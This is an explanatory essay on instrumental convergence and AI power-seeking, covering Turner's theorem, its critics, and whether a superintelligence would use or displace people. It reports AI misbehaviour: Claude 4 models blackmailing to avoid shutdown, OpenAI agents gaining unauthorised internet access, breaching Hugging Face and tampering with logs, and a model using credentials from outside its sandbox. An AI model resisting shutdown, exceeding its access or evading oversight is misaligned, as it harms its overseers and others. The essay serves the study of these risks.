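A self-improving system's final goals may be hard to predict, but some of its instrumental goals could be easier. Money helps with most of the things people want, so a stranger would probably like more of it, whatever they would spend it on. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, the same reasoning applies to AI, and agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental ones, such as staying in operation, becoming more capable and gaining resources.

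In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in sufficiently advanced AI of any design unless something explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge. People can have good instrumental reasons to do something, such as filing their tax returns, without having a drive to do it.

### Two goals with the same needs

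Suppose one superintelligence's final goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, and another's is to keep the world's coral reefs healthy. Neither goal includes survival, intelligence or power.

The pi system and the reef system would still both have a reason to stay in operation, since neither can pursue its goal once someone switches it off. Both would also benefit from improving themselves, because a better algorithm gets more digits out of the same chips and a better grasp of biology saves more coral. Both could use more resources too. The pi system needs chips and electricity, while the reef system needs ships, laboratories and perhaps influence over what people burn and where they fish. For similar reasons, each would tend to resist changes to its final goal.

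Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could have reason to seek extensive resources even if it had no rivals and did not care about status, which often leads people to pursue wealth beyond their basic needs. In his view, the value of resources depends on the available technology. With advanced enough technology, matter and energy could serve almost any goal, and distant resources would take little effort to obtain, because a single self-copying space probe could start colonising a large part of the universe. Even a system that cared only about one small region, such as a reef, could use material from elsewhere to build computers for better planning and stronger defences.

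Bostrom points out that this reasoning has limits. Gathering resources may not be worthwhile for a system that lacks the technology to use them, or whose competitors have already claimed them. Greater intelligence isn't always useful either. For example, the sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

Instrumental reasons can also make a system helpful. The reef system might work well with people as long as it needed their ships and consent. Bostrom warns against relying on this, because the same system would turn against people as soon as it expected to do better without them.

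### A theorem about keeping options open

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined a system that set out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and turned the planet and everyone on it into computers. An AI-assisted proof in November 2026 did not require this. Sceptics had long suspected that such stories project human motives onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) examined whether the argument works without assuming that machines resemble people.

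Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. We don't know which outcomes it values, so we draw each outcome's reward independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four outcomes is then equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of them require staying on, so staying on is best with probability 3/4, even if the agent has no wish to survive.

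Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a position as how well it could do from there, averaged over the different rewards it might have. If rewards range evenly from zero to one, the shutdown position has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The position with three options has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. The chance that staying on is best is also 3/4 because, with rewards spread this way, the chance that the shutdown reward falls below a given number equals that number. With a different spread, the power and the chance could differ.

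The theorem doesn't require random rewards. Any four different numbers, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The largest number falls on shutdown in six of these and on another outcome in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another set, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour heading for the larger set as favour the smaller one. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

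The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent always follows the best possible plan.
- Its environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- For the main result about shutdown, it maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that cares only about its next reward might have no preference for staying on.

Turner and colleagues only conjectured that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense. Even within the model, more power isn't always the better choice. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the action with more power is best for only a third of the possible rewards. This can happen because power measures how well the agent does on average, not how often an option is best.

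### Does counting outcomes predict behaviour?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks we can learn little about real systems from the theorem. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that going there is optimal for most reward functions. In the four-outcome example, splitting shutdown into nine versions would make some form of shutdown best in nine draws out of twelve.

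If AI systems behaved this way, developers could make them safe by offering them Dreamland. If a sensible system would instead treat all these states as much the same as being off, then the number of states is a poor guide to whether it would accept shutdown.

Thorstad also questions whether rearranging rewards shows how any particular agent is likely to act. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime. Likewise, developers don't assign rewards to outcomes at random, and a capable system might learn that disempowering people is worse than being switched off.

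Turner and colleagues acknowledged that some rearrangements are likelier than others, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to address this in 2023 by considering only goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. Under simplifying assumptions, they found that a trained agent would still be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their approach is closer to the problem in CoinRun, where two goals earned the same rewards, but it still requires an assumption about how likely each remaining goal is.

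Turner has since raised a more basic doubt, arguing that reward shapes a network during training without necessarily becoming its goal. A theorem about agents that maximise reward may therefore not apply to systems trained with reward. The theorem's lasting contribution is the narrower result that avoiding shutdown can be the best plan even for an agent that places no value on its own survival.

### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

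In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects to an earlier step in the argument. He argues that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve many of his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he would probably fail and he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an AI system whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to develop advanced technology first.

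Bostrom's argument depends on the idea that resources "promote" many goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that existing philosophical accounts of what it means to promote a goal don't support a dangerous version of his thesis.

Gallow tests the claim about pursuit with an imaginary superintelligence, Sia, whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires. In a single decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. This includes a choice between seizing resources and leaving them alone, because Sia may have desires about the seizing itself as well as its results.

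Gallow finds that, over a series of decisions, Sia is somewhat more likely to leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to choose acts that allow more choices later. The last tendency agrees with the four-outcome example, but none of the three is the same as seeking survival or resources. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Since playing leads to more possible choices, a randomly selected Sia is more likely to play.

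It is also unclear whether getting rid of people would give Sia more choices, since the presence of other agents gives it decisions to make. And a tendency may be too weak to matter. For example, someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to choose either.

Some people reply that gathering resources would have so little downside for a superintelligence that it would do so anyway. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so the reply depends on an assumption about what the superintelligence wants. He is right about downsides such as harm to people, which matter only to a system that minds causing harm. But greater ability would also reduce the risk of failure, which matters for almost any goal.

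In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis. He agrees that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. For example, an army and a laboratory make different things possible, so neither is simply more powerful. The exception is absolute or nearly absolute power. An option that let a system bring about any outcome would be at least as good as a more limited option for every goal that concerns only outcomes. The thesis may therefore predict little about everyday choices but more about a system with a good chance of taking control of everything.

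Gallow and Tarsney disagree largely because they let agents care about different things. Tarsney's agents judge only final outcomes, while Gallow's agent, Sia, may also object to the steps needed to reach them. A system that disliked taking control could turn down absolute power, so the prediction that AI systems will seek power depends on whether training produces that dislike.

### Would it take power at people's expense?

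Thorstad distinguishes between the claims that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but most of the evidence supports the first. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

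Thorstad argues that misalignment comes in degrees, in answer to the common reply that misaligned systems would lack such scruples. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous system would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else highly enough to outweigh it. He doubts that current examples of faulty goals, many from very simple systems, show misalignment nearly this severe.

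Thorstad discusses a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence with that goal and to say whether it would do this. The model replied that it would not, because its aim would be to save lives and end suffering. Thorstad takes this as evidence that language models don't follow badly worded goals as literally as the scenario assumes.

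The answer shows that GPT-4o understood what was wrong with the plan, but an answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do with real power. Kutasov and colleagues found that good behaviour in chat didn't reliably carry over to situations where a model could act on its own.

Defenders of the argument can also accept the bank example. Thorstad stays out of banks because of his other values, and a system that wanted only digits of pi would have no other values to stop it. Tarsney adds that if seeking power is a default tendency, developers can't be very confident that they have removed it before deploying a system. But he is unsure how much weight to give the argument, because it isn't clear how hard alignment will be. Instrumental convergence explains how a goal that leaves people out could become dangerous to them, but it gives no reason to think a system would have such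 a goal.

### Limited goals, caution and systems without firm goals

Even a goal with a limit might not stop a system from seeking resources. Bostrom points out that a system that wants exactly 32 paperclips could never be completely sure it had succeeded. If it had nothing else to do and gathering resources had no downside, it might keep gathering them to recount and inspect the paperclips.

This reply works only if the system loses nothing by using resources. If it already puts the chance of a mistake at one in a million, another inspection can raise its chance of success by at most that much, and even a tiny penalty for using resources would make it stop. A deadline would also help, as in Gallow's milk example. Limited goals therefore offer real protection if training can instil both the limit and the penalty. A company that wants a system to increase profits or cure diseases may not want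 such a limit.

Risk aversion could also hold a system back. Suppose it can achieve one unit of its goal by cooperating with people, or attempt a takeover that brings 1,000 units if it works and nothing if it fails. If it values every unit equally, attempting a takeover is better on average when the chance of success is above 0.1%. If each extra unit matters less to it, so that 1,000 units are worth only twice as much as one, the chance has to be above 50%.

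But cooperating with people is also risky for the system, because they might switch it off or replace it. If a takeover seemed nearly certain to succeed, a cautious system might consider it safer, and Bostrom expects systems to use spare resources for backups and defences. Gallow disputes that removing people would leave less to chance, since nobody can easily predict how people would respond to an attempt. A system's caution therefore protects people best while they can still resist.

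A third possibility is that advanced AI won't pursue goals strongly enough for any of this to apply. Gallow asks why a system couldn't play chess, manage someone's finances and direct air traffic without wanting anything. Omohundro, by contrast, expected self-improving systems to become more goal-directed. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, wasting resources on every trip. He thought a system that examined its own design would notice such weaknesses and remove them, so it would act more and more as though it were maximising a single measure of value.

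Bostrom and Tarsney both doubt that this pressure is so strong. An agent whose inconsistencies nobody exploits loses little by keeping them, and removing them takes effort. Tarsney gives a better reason to expect goal-directed systems, which is that people will choose to build them. A system that can carry out a long plan by itself can replace human labour, and developers already turn language models into agents by giving them an objective and the tools to pursue it. Such an agent may look for resources during a task even if it has no lasting goal of its own.

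### What present systems do

Tests of language models give mixed evidence for the thesis. Claude 4 models used blackmail to try to avoid shutdown, which fits the thesis, though they may only have been acting out a story. But Mazeika and colleagues measured a dislike of coercive power in larger models, which is evidence against it.

An incident at OpenAI in 2026 provides real-world evidence. About 1,200 of the company's agents were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests. As Chan and colleagues describe it, the agents instead set up a shared message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

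Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated agents that OpenAI had unintentionally given tasks they couldn't solve by legitimate means. Cotra, one of the researchers, noted that the agents worked hard to get better internet access because it might be useful to the group in general, not just for a particular cheat. That is very close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Some agents also gave up their own working environments to send information to others, so they weren't simply trying to keep themselves running. This fits Bostrom's point that a software agent with many copies has little reason to protect any one of them.

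A rival explanation is over-persistence, in which an agent keeps trying to finish a task when it should stop or ask for help. Reinforcement learning could produce this directly, because a model that tries one more approach sometimes earns a reward, while one that reports failure may earn nothing. Such an agent might try a password it wasn't supposed to use just because that was the next option, without any general interest in gaining access to computers.

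An over-persistent agent and an agent with a broader aim of gaining resources would behave much the same while a task is unfinished. Once the agent can succeed legitimately or has already finished, an over-persistent one should stop seeking resources. One with the broader aim would be more likely to collect access it didn't yet need, keep it afterwards and hide it from its developers. The impossible tasks at OpenAI fit over-persistence, while the effort to get generally useful internet access fits the broader aim somewhat better.

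The two can also overlap, because instrumental convergence doesn't require a lasting desire for resources. An agent that gathers them only to finish its current task still does what the thesis describes. But the OpenAI agents' behaviour is much weaker evidence that AI systems would try to take control from people, because that would require a larger aim and a willingness to do far more harm.

The distinction also affects what developers should do, since they could reduce over-persistence by rewarding agents for stopping and reporting that a task is impossible. Recent results suggest that this kind of behaviour can change quickly. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a model contained. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2 (Help Net Security,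 *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, November 2026).

The tests don't show why either model did this, so they can't separate the two explanations. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and part of the improvement could come from behaving better when it suspects a test. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

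## Could human brains or bodies be useful as computing resources?

In Minsky's thought experiment, an AI system turns the Earth into computers to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. In a later version, LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, the system converts the whole solar system and exterminates humanity in the process. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the hypothesis without such measures. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code.

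The thought experiment still applies to goals without a stopping point. A system that wanted to settle the Riemann hypothesis as early as possible, or to be as certain as possible of the answer, would always have some use for another computer. It also could not know in advance how many would be enough. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's observation that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

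In the best-known example, the AI has a goal it can never complete. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) describes a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, because its well-meaning programmers made a big mistake in designing its goals. It turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom chose an absurd goal to show that AI need not have human motives, not as a forecast.

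In both stories the system takes people and everything else apart for their atoms, as in Yudkowsky's remark, rather than plugging itself into human brains. In Minsky's story the atoms would become computronium, which Bostrom defines in *Science AMA series* as matter organised in the best possible way for computation. A living brain is not computronium, but it does compute, so an intact one might conceivably be useful to a system.

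### A brain compared with a chip

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and estimated how powerful a computer would have to be to do everything a brain can do. His main method was to estimate how many arithmetic operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, a computer would need to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform the same tasks. He compared the results with the computing needed to imitate parts of the brain, such as the retina, and with limits set by physics.

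Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough. He finds anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible, and gives a less than 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21. He calls these back-of-the-envelope figures and notes that neuroscientists have no consensus.

A brain runs on about 20 watts. Nvidia's B200, a widely used AI chip, performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in AI and draws about 1,000 watts. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain does half as much computing as the chip but about 25 times as much per watt. His range runs from the chip being four times as efficient as the brain to the brain being 2,500 times as efficient.

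The world's AI chips together probably perform around 4 × 10^22 operations per second, equivalent to 20 million B200s. The central estimate for 8.3 billion human brains is about 8 × 10^24, or 200 times as much. If the stock of chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would catch up in four to five years. On these figures alone, a system looking for computing power would have good reason to be interested in brains.

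### Why the raw figures mislead

Carlsmith estimates that a computer would need about 10^15 operations per second to replace a brain, but a brain can't supply that many operations to whoever controls it. Most people need several seconds to multiply a pair of two-digit numbers. Brains are very good at the tasks they evolved and learned to do, such as recognising faces, but very bad at arbitrary calculation. Carlsmith also points out that the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way, so a superintelligence with better software might match a person using far fewer operations than he estimates.

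Brains are also hard to reprogram. An operator can load a new program onto a chip in seconds. A brain's abilities depend largely on the strengths of roughly 100 trillion connections between its neurons, which nobody can read or set directly. The usual way to change them is to teach the person, which can take years. A system that could rewrite trillions of living connections one at a time could probably build better hardware instead.

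Getting data in and out of a brain is another problem. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) collects measurements of how quickly people process information when they type, play games, solve puzzles or memorise things. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information (the answer to one yes-or-no question), so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded gives a similar figure. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and a record holder memorised the one to be solved in about 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits per second.

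The other listed activities range from about 5 to 50 bits per second. The senses gather about a billion bits per second, but nearly all of that has no effect on what the person does.

At 10 bits per second each, all humans together output about 83 billion bits per second. A single B200 chip can exchange about 14 trillion bits per second with neighbouring chips, counting both directions, which is more than 150 times as much. This speed matters because the parts of a large computing job, such as training an AI model, must constantly exchange results.

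People can do a lot of thinking even when their output rate is low. A mathematician might work for a year and then write down one decisive line. People could therefore be useful for problems that divide into long, self-contained pieces. But a system that used people this way would be employing them as workers, so it would have to compare them with AI workers rather than with chips.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains why connecting to the brain with more electrodes might not do much to remove the bottleneck. The 10 bits per second measure how quickly a person can choose among several possible outcomes. Pressing a key slightly harder doesn't change the text, so it doesn't count. An implant could record millions of such details without making the person decide any faster. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that typing through an implant with a vast number of channels might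 be about as fast as making a phone call.

An advanced system could try to bypass the person's decisions and use the neurons directly. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, transmits about 10 bits per second, as much as the entire person, so billions of neurons could supply far more data. But their signals are mostly used for seeing, moving and staying alive, and using them for another purpose would raise the problem of reprogramming again.

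### The cost of keeping a brain running

The 20-watt figure covers only the brain. An adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses about 100 watts, which cuts the brain's advantage over the chip from 25-fold to about fivefold. Crops typically turn less than 1% of the sunlight falling on a field into food, so 100 watts of food requires at least 10,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels convert about 20% of sunlight into electricity, so they would produce 2,000 watts from the same sunlight, enough to run two B200s.

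Those two chips perform about 4 × 10^15 operations per second, four times the central estimate for a brain. At the top of Carlsmith's range, a brain would still perform 25 times as many as the chips, so this calculation alone doesn't settle the matter. But it removes most of the brain's apparent advantage, and the chips can run any program and don't need sleep, housing or medical care. The comparison ignores the energy needed to make and cool the chips.

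People are also a poor source of power. In the 1999 film *The Matrix*, machines keep people in pods as living batteries. A body gives off about 100 watts of heat, all of which comes from food. Since skin is only slightly warmer than a room, even an ideal engine could turn only about 5 of those watts into electricity. Burning the same food in a power station would yield several times more electricity.

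### Neurons grown for computing

Engineers have already used living neurons as computing parts without taking them from a human brain. Cortical Labs, an Australian company, and its academic partners grew about 800,000 neurons, some from mice and some from human stem cells, on a grid of electrodes. They connected the system, called DishBrain, to a simple version of the video game Pong. Pulses at different electrodes indicated where the ball was, and the cells' activity in certain areas moved the paddle up or down.

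The cells received a predictable signal after each hit and several seconds of random pulses after each miss. The researchers reported in 2022 that the cells' play improved within about five minutes, while cells without this feedback did not improve. The improvement was modest, and an ordinary computer can play Pong perfectly with a few lines of code.

In 2025 Cortical Labs began selling the CL1, a box that keeps human neurons alive on a chip for up to six months, for about $35,000. Programmers can use ordinary code to send signals to the cells and read the responses. Researchers can use such devices to study drugs and diseases as well as computation. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 100,000 times as many as DishBrain.

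Supporters of biological computing hope that neurons will learn from fewer examples than silicon and use less power. If they are right and a superintelligence wants vast numbers of neurons, it could grow them from stem cells, choose their type and layout, and leave out everything a person needs but a computer doesn't. It would then not need people as a source of neurons. Human brains would be attractive only if the system valued something that cultured neurons lack, such as the knowledge and skills a person has spent decades acquiring.

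### Bodies as matter and fuel

A system that didn't want people alive might still want the material in their bodies. If 8.3 billion people, including children, weigh 50 kilograms on average, their total mass is about 4 × 10^11 kilograms, compared with about 6 × 10^24 kilograms for the Earth. A body is roughly a fifth fat and a sixth protein by weight, which gives it about 10 million joules of chemical energy per kilogram.

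| What all living people contain | Amount | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Matter | 4 × 10^11 kg | Less than one part in 10^13 of the Earth, or about as much as the coal that miners dig up in two to three weeks |
| Carbon | 7 × 10^10 kg | The air contains more than 10,000 times as much |
| Chemical energy | 4 × 10^18 J | Two to three days of world energy use, or less than half a minute of the sunlight reaching the Earth |

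One body contains about as much energy as 15 litres of petrol, but it is mostly water, and drying it enough to burn would use about 15% of that energy. Bodies would also be a poor source of material for today's computers. They are mainly oxygen, carbon and hydrogen, with almost no silicon, which makes up more than a quarter of the Earth's crust. More advanced machines might use carbon instead, but coal is richer in carbon and easier to collect, because people can move and resist.

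The numbers make it very unlikely that a system would seek people out for their atoms while it had anything else to use. But people still wouldn't be safe from a system that would use everything it could. Soares points out that an indifferent system could take both the Sun and living things. On his account, it would burn living things if that yielded more energy than collecting them took. Even a tiny gain would be enough for a system whose goal has no stopping point.

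Soares's reasoning is correct if the collecting machines couldn't be put to better use. Early on they could, since a machine that gathers people could mine coal or build solar panels instead. Bodies might become the best option left as the system used up richer sources. But by then it would have taken over the farmland, sunlight and air that people depend on, and there would probably be no living people left to collect.

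### Land, sunlight and heat

The more serious danger is that a system would use things people need, with no interest in the people themselves. Soares's main argument is about energy. All life on Earth contains about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, which corresponds to roughly 2 × 10^22 joules. That is 5,000 times the energy in human bodies, but only a little more than the energy of the sunlight that reaches the planet in a day. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of living things yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. He says he hasn't checked the figure for years, but it is about right on land.

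A one-time gain in energy of that kind might be useful to a system that benefits from acting quickly. Soares suggests that the extra energy could speed up the system's thinking, its technology or its spacecraft. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so a faster start would let the system reach more of them. This applies only to a system that aims to reach distant galaxies, and it would still have to weigh the energy against the time spent burning forests.

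The Sun is a much larger resource. Soares notes that if a system surrounded the Sun with collectors or took it apart, the Earth would freeze even if the system never touched anyone. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a system might give up very little by sparing it, but an indifferent system would have no reason to give up even that much.

A system could do enormous harm without enclosing the Sun. Suppose it used 2 × 10^15 watts, about 100 times what people use now. Solar panels on the ground, at 20% efficiency and in average sunlight, would have to cover about 54 million square kilometres to supply this. That is more than a third of all land and more than all of today's farmland and pasture together. People would starve from the loss of farmland long before the system had a use for their bodies.

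Ground-based solar panels mostly capture sunlight that would have warmed the surface anyway. If the system used nuclear fusion, or beamed power down from space, it would need much less land but would add heat to the planet, because nearly all the energy a computer uses ends up as heat. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 extra watts per square metre and eventually warms the Earth by around 3°C. Spread over the whole globe, 2 × 10^15 watts of waste heat is also about 4 watts per square metre, so it would cause about as much warming. If an AI economy doubled its energy use every year from today's level, it would reach that amount in about seven years.

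Further growth would be lethal. Suppose the waste heat equalled all the sunlight the Earth absorbs, about 1.2 × 10^17 watts or 6,000 times present energy use. The planet would then have to radiate twice as much heat to keep its temperature steady. Radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so

T_new = T_old × 2^(1/4) ≈ 288 K × 1.19 ≈ 342 K

and the average surface temperature would go from about 15°C to 69°C. This leaves out the extra water vapour in a hotter atmosphere, which would trap still more heat. Machines can work at that temperature and people cannot, so a system with no interest in people would have little reason to stop earlier.

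### Could better computers avoid the heat?

More efficient computers would produce less heat for the same work, but physics limits how far this can go. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release heat of at least

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A brain running on 20 watts could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second, and Carlsmith used this kind of reasoning to set an upper bound on the computing needed to match it.

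A B200 uses about 5 × 10^−13 joules per operation, more than 100 million times Landauer's limit for one bit. The comparison is rough because each operation handles many bits, but there is clearly a lot of room for improvement. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain uses 2 × 10^−14 joules per operation, which is also far above the limit. This is another reason to doubt that a superintelligence would settle for brains when it could design its own hardware.

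Better efficiency would protect people only if the system had a fixed amount of computing to do. A system with an open-ended goal would use the energy it saved to compute more, and its total heat would depend on how much power it could get. Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, so a computer designed to erase almost nothing could in principle go below it. But nobody has built a practical machine like this, and even one that produced no heat would need land and materials.

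The minimum heat in this formula falls with temperature, so a computer at 3 degrees above absolute zero could erase about 100 times as many bits per joule as one at room temperature. Space also offers constant sunlight and far more room to get rid of heat. A patient system might therefore do most of its computing away from the Earth.

Whether that would happen soon enough for people depends on how growth begins. The factories, mines and power lines that a new superintelligence could use are all on Earth, and launching equipment would be slow and expensive at first, so expanding on the ground might be the quickest way to get into space. In that case, the danger would be greatest in the early years, when the system was growing fast and still on Earth. The amount of harm would depend on how soon industry in space could replace industry on the ground, which nobody knows.

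### Being used and being displaced

An AI that used people as processors would have to keep them alive, so it would at least have a reason to prevent human extinction. But an AI could also displace people without having any use for them, as builders do to ants when they pour concrete over a nest.

The human brain's weakness as a computer is therefore only partly reassuring. A system that decided brains weren't worth using would have no reason to put anyone in a pod, but it would also lose one possible reason to keep people fed.

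The two dangers also call for different safeguards. Ordinary technical progress is likely to produce better chips, which would reduce the incentive to use brains. It offers no similar protection for land, sunlight or a livable temperature, because better chips make each square metre of solar panels more valuable. Protection from displacement would have to come from limits on the system's growth that people could enforce, or from the system's own goals. An instruction not to harm anyone might not be enough if the system interpreted harm as direct injury, since it could still heat the oceans.

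To displace people, the system would have to seek far more energy than they use today, be able to take it, and give almost no weight to what happens to them. A system that needed only a few more data centres would compete with people for electricity and water, as many companies already do, but it would not threaten human survival.

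## Would it keep people for their labour, for trade or because sparing them is cheap?

Every AI system today depends on people for its chips, electricity and repairs. Technicians replace failed parts in data centres, crews keep power lines working, and chip factories need pure chemicals and precise components from many countries. The machine that prints the finest patterns on AI chips has more than 100,000 parts, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells it. A system that wrecked these industries would eventually lose the hardware it runs on.

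### How long would it need human workers?

To do without people, a system would need machines to mine, refine, manufacture, transport, repair and build their own replacements. Robots already do some of this. Factories use more than four million industrial robots, mostly for repetitive jobs, such as welding, in spaces designed for them, and companies have begun using humanoid robots to move parts and boxes. But in 2026 no robot workforce does all the work from mining to running data centres. AI may speed up robot design, but people or machines still have to build the robots and their factories.

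Korhonen (2026), in *KILL ALL HUMANS...and then what?*, built a toy model of this dependence. It tracks human industry (H), industry that machines run by themselves (M) and working computers (C):

dH/dt = r_H H(1 − H) − D(M) H

dM/dt = r_M C S(H,M)(1 − M) − δ_M M

dC/dt = r_C (S(H,M) − C)

Human industry recovers at a rate set by r_H, while the AI damages it at rate D. S is the industrial support available to the AI from people or machines. It rises sharply once machine industry passes a threshold. Machine industry wears out at rate δ_M and needs both support and working computers to grow.

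If D is constant, human industry settles at 1 − D/r_H. Damage at half the recovery rate therefore cuts it in half, and damage at or above the recovery rate destroys it. If human industry is destroyed before machine industry passes the threshold, the computers fail too, and the machines stop expanding. Korhonen calls this "a complicated murder-suicide". An AI can avoid it by delaying its attack until machine industry is mature, so dependence on human industry gives it a reason to wait only until then.

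Korhonen's parameter values are illustrative, so the model can't be used to estimate how long that would take. It also treats human industry as a single quantity. A real AI might keep the power stations and chip factories going while neglecting everything else, stockpile spare chips, or get by on far fewer computers than the world has now. It might not have to treat its workers well. It could pay them, threaten them or hire them through a company without revealing who was in charge.

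### What comparative advantage promises

Economists have a well-known reason to expect trade even between very unequal partners. The principle of comparative advantage holds that both sides can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates it with these energy costs:

| Producer | One hamburger | One cat video |
|---|---|---|
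| Person | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules |

Suppose a person uses 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a video, while an AI uses 5 joules to make a hamburger and 20 to make a video. The AI is far more efficient at both, but a video takes it as much energy as four hamburgers, while a video takes the person only as much as one. If the person makes a video and trades it for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

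Trade on these terms might not keep anyone alive. The AI can make a video for 20 joules, so it will never give a person more than that for one. A person who had to buy the energy to make the video would need at least 500 times what the AI gave them for it, so the trade helps only because the person already has 10,000 joules.

The AI might also prefer to seize the person's energy. Trading saves it 10 joules per video, whereas seizing the energy would gain it 10,000 joules, enough for 500 videos. The principle compares trading only with leaving each other alone, so it doesn't show whether seizure would gain the AI more.

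Horses still had a comparative advantage in some tasks after the car arrived. They could pull carts, but often did not earn enough to cover their hay and stabling. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960. Yudkowsky points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that the usual arithmetic of comparative advantage depends on the assumption that everyone's labour goes on existing.

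### Could wages fall below the cost of food?

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, examines what might happen to wages if AI could do every job, including physical work. In a standard model of the economy, output is AL^aK^b, where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labour:

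wage = aAL^(a−1)K^b

Suppose a, the exponent on labour, is 0.6 and b, the exponent on capital, is 0.3. If AI multiplies the supply of labour by 100 and nothing else changes, wages fall by 84%. If capital also grows 100-fold, wages fall by 37%, and technology that is 1.6 times as productive would cancel that loss. The two exponents add up to less than one because some inputs, such as land, stay fixed as labour and capital grow.

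Barnett thinks better technology could keep wages up for many years. But technology has physical limits, and he expects the scarcity of land and energy to push wages down eventually. In an economy with only human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because starvation would reduce the supply of labour. They can if AI workers run on less energy than people need. He puts the chance of wages crashing below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

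Other writers are more hopeful. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people are far from perfect substitutes for AI and that the owners of AI will spend part of their gains on things people make. This argument is based on history and is presented as plausible, not mathematically certain. The economist Noah Smith says in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that well-paid human work is possible however good AI gets, but not guaranteed.

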